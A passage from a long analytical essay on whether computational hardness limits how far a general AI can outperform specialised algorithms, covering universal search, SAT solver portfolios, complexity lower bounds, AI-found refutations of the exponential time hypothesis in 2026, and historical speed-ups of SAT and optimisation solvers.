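- With another 10%, it works out what those time limits are for the case at hand.
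- With the remaining 80%, it runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

The total time is at most 5*t* + *d* · *s* + *c*. Here *t* is the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, *s* is the time needed to calculate that limit, and *c* and *d* are constants that depend on the program but not on the size of the case. For large cases, if the limit is quick to calculate, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the proven limit of the best such program.

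Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The textbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one whose running time grows only as *n*²·⁸¹. Suppose there is an undiscovered method whose running time grows as *n*² log *n*, and that a proof of its speed exists. Hutter's algorithm would already match it, apart from the factor of five and the constants.

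The constants again make this useless in practice. *c* roughly doubles with every extra bit of proof length. If the proof takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, *c* is more than 10³⁰² steps. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and treats the result partly as a warning that big-O notation can be misleading. The algorithm also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, so somebody would still have to tell it about the bakery's flour and the railway bridge.

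Premise 2 of the bottleneck argument is that a general reasoner cannot outdo specialised algorithms at their own tasks. These results do not support that premise as a claim about how running time grows with problem size, because a general method can match the growth rate of every specialised program of the right kind. The premise does hold for constant factors when the general method starts with no knowledge.

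Knowledge reduces the factor. Ray Solomonoff observed in the 1980s that experience with earlier problems allows shorter descriptions of useful programs, for instance by reusing their parts. Achille and Soatto (2025) extended this idea to agents based on language models in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They proved that the greatest possible speed-up from training is 2 to the power of the number of bits of information the training data share with the solution, so each relevant bit the system has already learned can halve the search time.

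Suppose that training lets a system describe a 100-bit program in 20 bits. The slowdown falls from a factor of about 10³⁰ to about a million, so a job that takes the specialised program one second takes at most 12 days instead of longer than the age of the universe. With a 10-bit description, it takes at most 17 minutes. Achille and Soatto also proved that the saving cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, so a system can gain more from experience of a complicated world than of a simple one. Like Levin's search, their theory covers only tasks whose answers can be checked. It does not show how many bits any existing model has saved.

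A library of existing tools saves bits in the same way. Ten bits are enough to name any one of 1,024 solvers, however long their code is. A general system with such a library only has to choose which solver to run, rather than rediscover it.

### Choosing among solvers

In 1976 John Rice set out the "algorithm selection problem", the problem of choosing which of several algorithms will perform best on a particular problem instance by some measure, such as shortest expected running time. The usual approach had been to test all the algorithms on typical instances and always use the one with the best average performance. That approach ignores algorithms that are poor on average but excellent on certain instances.

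The best-known early success was SATzilla, a program for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers translate many scheduling, planning and chip-checking problems into this form. By 2007 there were dozens of SAT solvers, and none was best on every problem.

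In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe how the program of that name works (this is Frank Hutter, not Marcus). During development, they ran each solver on a large collection of problems and fitted a statistical model that predicts its running time from features of the problem. Given a new problem, SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds in case the problem is easy. If they fail, it measures the problem's features, partly through brief trial searches. It then predicts how long each solver would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If measuring the features takes too long, it uses a fixed backup solver.

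SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants. On a mixed collection of problems, it took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for the best of its component solvers, and it solved 20% more problems within the time limit. It was more than three times as fast as its best component on randomly generated problems, but only about 23% faster on industrial ones, whose features also took much longer to measure. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) presents a selector that looks up the most similar past problems, and describes it as simpler and more efficient than SATzilla.

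A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that two solvers each take 1 second on their own kind of problem and 100 seconds on the other kind, and that both kinds are equally common. Either solver alone averages 50.5 seconds. A selector that takes half a second to decide and is right 95% of the time averages

0.5 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.45 seconds.

This is nearly eight times as fast as either solver alone. A selector that is right only about 50.5% of the time would still match the speed of either solver. But if 99% of the problems are of one kind, the solver for that kind averages 1.99 seconds alone, which is faster than using the original selector.

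Most of the 6.45 seconds comes from the selector's rare mistakes, and combining the solvers can avoid most of that delay. If the computer alternates between the two solvers, one of them finishes after about 2 seconds in every case. If it instead runs the selector's choice and changes to the other solver after 2 seconds without an answer, the average falls to 1.6 seconds. Alternating gets slower as the number of solvers grows, taking about 20 seconds with 20 of them. Universal search is the extreme case, in which the computer switches among all possible programs.

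The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms, because the selector and its solvers together form a single algorithm. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, mistakenly claims that such an AI is exempt. In the case with two candidates, any rule for choosing whether to look at A or B first still needs 1.25 looks on average. SATzilla outperforms its component solvers because SAT problems have features that indicate which solver will be fast, and because it can read the formula instead of treating it as a black box.

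SATzilla also depended on people for the more general part of the work. Xu and colleagues note that finding useful features usually takes an expert's knowledge of the field, and they had to assemble the solvers and training problems as well. A general AI might do these jobs for many kinds of problem at once, which would be a working version of the ensemble intelligence in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*

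### Selecting and building

On any single problem, a selector can be no faster than the best solver available to it. In the example, even a perfect selector that took no time to decide would average 1 second. If one solver were already best on every problem, choosing between solvers would save no time. People can use selectors too, as the SATzilla team did, so selection gives a general AI a lasting lead only if the AI chooses better than people using their own selectors.

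A system that builds new solvers, as some AI systems now do, is not subject to this limit. If it wrote a solver that took a tenth of a second on both kinds of problem, it would be ten times as fast as perfect selection between the old ones. The theorems rule out a simple, fast method that wins everywhere, but they allow a general system to beat every specialised algorithm it starts with by selecting, combining or replacing them. How much it could gain by replacing them depends on the room for improvement on each task, which none of these theorems measures.

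## What computational complexity limits and what it leaves open

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove how much room for improvement is left. Sorting is the standard example, and it supports premise 3 of the bottleneck argument about as well as any task could.

### A task with almost no headroom

Suppose a program has to sort a list and can learn about it only by comparing two items at a time. Three items can start in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons have only 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. At least two of the six orders must then give the same results. The program would rearrange both in the same way and get one of them wrong, so some lists need a third comparison.

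The same reasoning works for a list of any length. A list of *n* different items can be in *n*! orders, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, and *k* comparisons have at most 2ᵏ combinations of results. A method that always sorts correctly therefore needs 2ᵏ to be at least *n*!, which means

*k* ≥ log₂(*n*!).

For a million items, this floor is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort needs at most about 18.95 million, so no comparison method, whether designed by a human or a machine, can cut this worst case by more than about 2.4%.

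The lower limit on comparisons doesn't apply to radix sort, because it never compares items with each other. To sort 42, 17 and 12, it first puts the numbers into piles by their last digit, which gives 42, 12, 17. It then sorts them into piles by their first digit, keeping the order within each pile, which gives 12, 17, 42. Sorting a million six-digit numbers this way takes six passes, or six million placements. The method works for numbers and words, but not when a program can only check which of two items comes first.

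The bound also counts comparisons rather than running time. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that quicksort usually runs faster than merge sort, even though its worst case is much slower. Another method, Timsort, exploits the existing order in a list, and many real lists are already partly in order. Confirming that a million items are fully in order takes only 999,999 comparisons. A general AI could save some time by noticing such features of its data, but any method has to read the whole list.

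### Problems that are hard together

Few tasks have a proven lower bound on computation so close to what the best known method needs. For most of the problems companies give to solvers, researchers have shown only that the problems are about as hard as each other.

Complexity theorists count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class of those in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a delivery plan that costs less than €500?" belongs to NP because the plan is the evidence.

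The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In it, someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. Finding such a group is much harder, because even 1,000 people form more than 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

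A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. For example, a program can quickly turn any SAT formula into a network of friendships that contains a group of mutual friends of a required size exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A fast way to find such groups would therefore also solve SAT quickly. Tens of thousands of problems in NP, including the yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem, are linked in this way, so either all of them can be solved in polynomial time or none can.

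Most experts believe that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI released one of its models' solutions to 372 major open problems. According to Scott Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, the company had tried about 4,000. P versus NP was not among those solved, and Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

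A proof either way might change little in practice, because polynomial time describes only how the number of steps grows with the input size, *n*. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as easy, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps when *n* is 2. At *n* = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs only about 21,000, even though it counts as hard.

### Lower bounds that depend on a hypothesis

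Even if P ≠ NP, SAT might take 2ⁿ steps or far fewer, and a problem with an *n*² algorithm might also have an *n*¹·⁵ one. To study how much room remains for faster algorithms, researchers adopted more precise hypotheses and worked out their consequences.

The best-known examples concern SAT formulas. These consist of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "van 1 goes north or van 2 goes south or van 3 stays in the depot". In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three conditions. Trying every assignment of "true" and "false" to *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ. With 100 variables, that reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 8 × 10²⁰.

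The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, allows further progress of this kind but limits it. Under ETH, there is some constant *c* above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns clauses of any fixed length *k*. Under SETH, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as *k* grows, so no single method can beat exhaustive search by a fixed percentage in the exponent for every *k*.

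A lower bound that assumes one of these hypotheses is called conditional because it holds only if the hypothesis is true. One example concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes, insertions and deletions that turns one string into another. The edit distance between "kitten" and "sitting" is three. Spell checkers and programs that compare DNA use this measure. The standard method fills in a table with one row for each letter of the first string and one column for each letter of the second, so two strings of a million letters each need a trillion entries.

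In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two strings of length *n* in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. Their proof splits the variables of a SAT problem into two halves. With 60 variables, each half has *N* = 2³⁰ possible assignments, or about a billion. The formula has a solution exactly when an assignment from one half and an assignment from the other together satisfy every clause. Checking all the pairs takes about *N*² = 2⁶⁰ steps, which is no better than exhaustive search. A method that found a satisfying pair in *N*¹·⁹ steps would need only 2⁵⁷ steps, or 2⁰·⁹⁵ᵛ for *v* variables, which SETH rules out. Backurs and Indyk showed how to encode the two lists of assignments as strings whose edit distance reveals whether such a pair exists, so a substantially faster method for edit distance would refute SETH.

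Fortnow used edit distance as an example in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that researchers could not be completely confident in hypotheses such as SETH, but that these hypotheses still pointed to extreme hardness because nobody was likely to disprove them soon. This was a reasonable argument for premise 3, and it held up for ten years.

### The refutation of October 2026

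On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved ETH false, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

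Both companies translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. OpenAI arranged for the complexity theorists Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its result.

According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is 2 to the power of O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*), apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below *c* · *n* for any positive constant *c*, which is impossible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

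The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The table shows its size, assuming the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. Exhaustive search corresponds to a fraction of 1.

| Number of variables, *n* | Exponent as a fraction of *n* |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | 0.31 |

The real algorithm needs far larger problems than this before it helps. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the running time above tries every assignment on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does so up to 2 to the power of ten billion variables. No computer could store a problem of either size. Voss's *AI Models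 Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), citing Anthropic's own analysis, reports that the company's algorithm overtakes brute force only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The result also does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Translating the problem into 3-SAT does not help, because the translation has too many variables. A simple translation needs a variable for every combination of a city and a position in the tour, which is 10,000 variables for 100 cities. Even a 3-SAT method whose exponent was only a tenth of the number of variables would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps the direct method takes.

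Many conditional lower bounds have nevertheless lost their support, including the one for edit distance and one that had implied the obvious method for finding groups of *k* mutual friends was essentially the best possible. As Fortnow points out, the bounds may still be true. The table method for edit distance may be close to optimal, but the conditional proof is no longer a reason to think so.

Earlier in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published algorithms that disproved two other long-held hypotheses. Both algorithms were based on a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. The first hypothesis was that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, takes essentially *n*² steps. The new algorithm takes on the order of *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹². The second was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes essentially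 *n*³ steps, and the new algorithm for that takes on the order of *n*²·⁹⁹⁹⁵.

Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. It would halve the steps only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch recalls why he had believed all three hypotheses. His reasons for 3SUM in 2024 were that many people had tried and failed to beat *n*², and that it was his opinion. He had somewhat better grounds for P ≠ NP, since a fast method for SAT would make every problem in NP easy, while only about 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent in difficulty to 3SUM. He now suggests conjecturing lower bounds of *n*¹·⁵ for 3SUM and *n*²·²⁵ for APSP, though an AI may break those too.

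Where no lower bound exists, experts usually judge an algorithm close to optimal because nobody has managed to improve it. This matters for premise 3, because those failures may reflect the limits of the people who tried as well as the difficulty of the problem. The events of October show that AI can overturn such judgements, but they have not yet shown that doing so speeds up work on practical problems. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he expected the ideas behind them to become useful once people understood them.

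### New proofs of limits

AI models have also proved that some improvements are impossible. The most important of these results, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the permanent and the determinant, two ways of calculating a single number from a square table of numbers. For both, we choose one entry from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen entries together, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

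Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its determinant is

1 × (45 − 48) − 2 × (36 − 42) + 3 × (32 − 35) = 0,

and its permanent is

1 × (45 + 48) + 2 × (36 + 42) + 3 × (32 + 35) = 450.

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. For the determinant, a standard shortcut uses the minus signs to avoid computing almost all of them and takes a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, which has natural uses. For example, if each row is a driver, each column is a van, and an entry is 1 when the driver can drive that van and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every driver a van of their own.

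In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that such calculations can evaluate in a polynomial number of operations, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. In November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that the two classes differ. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of a table with *n* rows needs at least 2 to the power of Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. (Ω is the counterpart of O for lower bounds and also hides a constant factor.)

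This limit doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis, so greater intelligence cannot overcome it. But like the refutation of ETH, it is asymptotic. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is only about *n*²·⁷ for a table with a million rows, and it doesn't reach *n*¹⁰ until the table has about 10³⁰¹ rows.

The result also applies only to methods that use addition and multiplication. An ordinary computer can work with the individual binary digits of the numbers, much as radix sort works with decimal digits, and nobody has proved that this doesn't help, so the result leaves P versus NP open. The same restriction applies to another proof from that month, which Gasarch discusses in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). That proof shows that the exponent in the newest algorithm for multiplying square tables is optimal among arithmetic methods.

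Another limit applies to approximate answers. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in its October release along with other conjectures, implies that many problems are NP-hard even when a fairly good answer would do. Suppose a city wants a camera at one or both ends of every street, using as few cameras as possible. A simple method finds a street with no camera at either end, puts one at each end, and repeats until every street is covered. The streets it picks share no junctions, so any solution needs a separate camera for each, and the method uses at most twice the minimum. The Unique Games proof implies that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant factor below 2, such as 1.99.

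But these are guarantees for every conceivable city. A solver may still find the best possible arrangement of cameras for a particular city.

### From hard problems to weak AI

Several writers have argued from results like these that no AI can get very far ahead of people. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, wrote that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemistry is still hard to simulate.

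Naam applied this to the design of AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally capable successor with almost no effort. Naam's calculation also holds the amount of computing fixed.

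Progress does not stop either if difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. Suppose that reaching level *x* takes *x*² units of research in total, and that an AI at level *x* does *x* units a year. Its level then rises by half a unit every year, from 1 to 10 in 18 years and from 10 to 19 in another 18. That is too slow for the sudden runaway Naam was arguing against, but the level keeps rising without limit. If the total research needed doubled with each level instead, the result would be much closer to what Naam had in mind. Going from level 10 to 11 would take about a century, and going from 20 to 21 about 50,000 years. The argument therefore depends on how the difficulty of AI research grows, which no theorem in complexity theory addresses.

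Machines can outperform people even at computationally hard problems. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, pointed to proofs that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, and concluded that people who push forward the boundary of such problems need not worry about running out of work for now. But chess and Go, his examples of what AI had already achieved, are computationally hard in the same sense, as Gwern notes, and machines beat everyone at them.

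Mathematics has since become a better counterexample. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Nobody has shown that P = NP, but AI systems find proofs anyway. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that an AI able to fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off. He did not imagine then that models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

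The most recent version of the argument is *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) by Keith Adams, a software engineer who worked at Facebook's AI research lab from its early days. Adams objects that people reason about superintelligence without a technical definition of intelligence. Hardness does have a technical definition, and it applies to every possible solver because it is a property of problems. He expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI just as they limit people, and he suggests that anyone who wants to contain AI should build the obstacles out of hard problems.

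Adams is right that no system can beat a lower bound, however clever it is. But two solvers can get very different results on the same hard problem. In the tests by Xiu and colleagues, the routes that a language model wrote out itself were far worse than PyVRP's, although the problem was NP-hard for both. To conclude that AI's lead over civilisation will be small, Adams would have to show that civilisation already solves its problems nearly as well as their hardness allows.

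His argument is most convincing for cryptography, because cryptographers deliberately look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, whereas a delivery company faces whatever problem its customers happen to create. Even in cryptography, the security of most practical systems depends on unproven hypotheses.

### Gwern's reply to each premise

Gwern reconstructs the argument from complexity as follows: if tasks are computationally hard, an AI can solve only slightly larger problems than humans can, which brings only slightly greater rewards and has only small consequences in the long run. Gwern considers the argument valid but thinks each premise is false or at least questionable.

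Problems that arise in practice are often much easier than the worst cases that proofs of hardness concern. Researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and one SAT solver handled an airport planning problem with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow says that people who want a problem they cannot solve now have to go looking for one.

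Accepting an approximate answer makes even more problems manageable. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) traces how the best guarantee has improved for travelling salesman problems in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In 1976, researchers found a fast method whose tours are never more than 1.5 times the shortest length. In 2020, others lowered this factor by 1/10³⁶. Actual routes can be much closer to the optimum than these guarantees, which still allow tours almost 50% longer than the shortest. The world tour described earlier was within 0.05% of the optimum.

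A method that makes random choices can also be faster than one that must never fail. If each run has at most a 50% chance of missing the answer, and the program can recognise a correct answer, 20 independent runs reduce the chance of failure to less than one in a million.

Sometimes the best way to deal with a hard problem is to change it. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that drives less well than a person. The owner can paint lines on the floor so the robot always knows where it is. A delivery company that persuades 40 customers to use one parcel locker replaces 40 stops with one, which may save more than any improvement in the solver. Finding such changes takes general reasoning, and a lower bound for the original problem doesn't apply to the new one.

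Fortnow says computing is heading for a world he calls "Optiland", where people have most of the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. He asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means. He also expects that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind the leading practical SAT solvers.

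This is a good reply to Naam, but it supports the bottleneck argument. If existing solvers come within 0.05% of the optimum, a general AI could barely improve on their answers, and civilisation already has those solvers. The hardness of a problem is a weak reason to expect a general AI's lead to be small, and a better reason is that existing software already solves some problems almost perfectly.

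Besides improving its code and chips, an agent can buy more computers. The table shows the largest problem it can solve with a billion steps and with a million times as many, ignoring constants.

| Steps needed | Largest *n* with 10⁹ steps | Largest *n* with 10¹⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 31,622 | 31,622,776 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 217 | 362 |
| 2ⁿ | 29 | 49 |

The extra computing makes the largest feasible problem a thousand times larger with an *n*² method, but adds only 20 variables with a 2ⁿ search. Naam's argument works well for the bottom row and badly for the top one.

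The same steepness can make a better algorithm far more valuable than more hardware. An agent with a 1.1ⁿ method and a billion steps can solve problems with 217 variables, while a rival with a 2ⁿ method and a million times the computing power can handle only 49. Nobody knows whether a 1.1ⁿ method exists for the worst cases of 3-SAT. Such a method would exist if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) were false, but ETH has been neither proved nor refuted, and the method might still be too slow to use in practice.

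**Small differences with large effects.** Returns to brainpower diminish steeply among animals, as Gwern shows by comparing neuron counts. A mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat about 760 million, yet the cat is not ten times as clever. Humans have about 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and have transformed the planet. The comparison is suggestive at best, because culture and language account for much of what humans have done, but it shows that diminishing returns at each step are compatible with an enormous overall difference.

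In competition, small differences can also decide who wins, as with the shipping company described earlier.

**Advantages that add up.** The chess estimate mentioned earlier shows how an advantage grows with repetition. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The formula behind chess ratings gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358) / 400)) ≈ 0.94.

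If we treat this as a 94% chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo wins about 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win at least three games. Komodo's chance of losing falls from about 6% in a single game to about 0.2% in a match.

The smaller a player's edge, the more games it takes for that edge to decide the outcome reliably. A player who wins 55% of games wins about 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches. Repetition helps only if better play can improve the result. In noughts and crosses, anyone who plays correctly can force a draw, so a superintelligence would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old, however many they played.

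## How fast specialised algorithms have improved

If a task has no known lower bound close to the best known method, the main evidence about how much further its algorithms can improve is how much they have improved so far. Algorithms that kept getting faster for decades were far from optimal at the start. Past improvement doesn't show how much room is left, but premise 3 is harder to believe if experts have declared algorithms finished and then seen them improve a thousandfold.

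### Progress across textbook algorithms

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting by comparisons. The study includes only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counts an improvement only when a new method reduces the growth rate of the worst-case running time.

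Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one. The share of families that improved faster than computer chips did between 1978 and 2017 depends on problem size.

| Problem size, *n* | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
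|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly with problem size saves more on larger problems. Suppose an old method takes *n*² steps and a new one takes 50*n*, where *n* is the problem size. The last column of the next table converts the speedup into years of hardware progress, using the Computing Community Consortium (2024) figure of a 30,000-fold hardware gain over 30 years, or about 41% a year.

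| *n* | Old method, *n*² | New method, 50*n* | Speed-up | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 20 | 9 years |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 50 million | 20,000 | 29 years |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 50 billion | 20 million | 49 years |

With fewer than 50 items, the new method is slower than the old one.

Sherry and Thompson left out constant factors such as the 50 here. To check whether this mattered, they worked out the full number of steps for the first and last methods in 65% of the families, and found almost no tendency for the constants to grow. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, because the methods with the best growth rates have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had implemented them.

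One of the most improved algorithm families solves the "maximum subarray" problem. Given a list of daily profits and losses, for example, the task is to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The obvious method adds up every possible run, which takes about *n*³ steps for a list of *n* entries. In 1982, five years after the problem was first posed, Jay Kadane found a method that reads the list once. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and records the highest total so far. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, the running total goes 3, 0, 4, 6, 5, so the answer is 6. On a list of a million entries, Kadane's method takes about a trillion times fewer steps than the obvious one.

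The survey leaves out a lot of practical progress. It excludes approximate methods and programs that spread the same work over several processors. Sherry and Thompson also score a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because large cases remain infeasible either way. By that rule, algorithms for the travelling salesman problem have not improved, despite the 85,900-city tour mentioned earlier.

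### Old solvers on new computers

When algorithms are tested on real problems, newer programs usually run on newer computers. The cleanest way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run old and new programs on both old and new computers. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems at least one solver in each group solved.

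| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Newer solvers | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer tied with old solvers on the new one. Compared individually, the newer solvers did slightly better, solving between 77 and 106 problems on the old computer, while the older solvers solved between 71 and 93 on the new one.

The share of progress due to software depends on which upgrade we count first, so we can't simply credit software and hardware with half each. Upgrading both raises the number of problems solved from 87 to 198, a gain of 111. If we upgrade the software first, it adds 37 of these, or a third. If we upgrade the computer first, the software then adds 74, or two thirds. The two kinds of progress strengthen each other, perhaps partly because developers tune their programs to the machines of their day. MapleSat19, which won a major solver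 competition in 2019, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three newer solvers on the old one.

### Optimisation solvers

Linear programming (LP) means choosing quantities that make some total as large or small as possible within given limits, where every quantity contributes in proportion to its size. An early example was finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of vans to send. Airlines, refineries and logistics companies use both.

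*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) recounts that the first substantial diet calculation, a linear programming (LP) problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days by hand. By the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the standard simplex method, specialists generally thought that LP software had matured and that only faster machines would speed it up. A new theoretical method introduced in 1984 revived interest in the field, including the simplex method. Between 1988 and 2004, by Bixby's measurements of the solver CPLEX, better algorithms made LP about 3,300 times faster and better machines made it about 1,600 times faster.

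Commercial MIP solvers, by contrast, changed little between the early 1970s and the late 1990s because their developers did not use the relevant theory that researchers were steadily publishing. In 1998, CPLEX's developers systematically added these ideas, and the new version was more than ten times as fast as the previous one.

Bixby also tested twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical computers. Multiplying the average gains from each version to the next gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of only 68 times.

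Much of the difference comes from problems that the old version could not finish. With a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a problem that the new version solves in 30 seconds counts as at most a thousandfold gain. If the old version would have needed a year, the real gain is about a millionfold. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit, so many gains were capped this way. Bixby's figure has a different weakness, which is that he multiplied averages from different sets of problems, because each comparison left out those that neither version could solve. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a figure of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015, which needs similar caution.

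Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, give a more cautious estimate for the years since. To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran the same old solver on a computer from around 2001 and on a modern one, which was about 20 times as fast. They then compared old and new solvers on the modern computer, using the fastest available solver for each problem. Better algorithms made LP about nine times faster and MIP about 50 times faster, so the total gains including hardware were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold.

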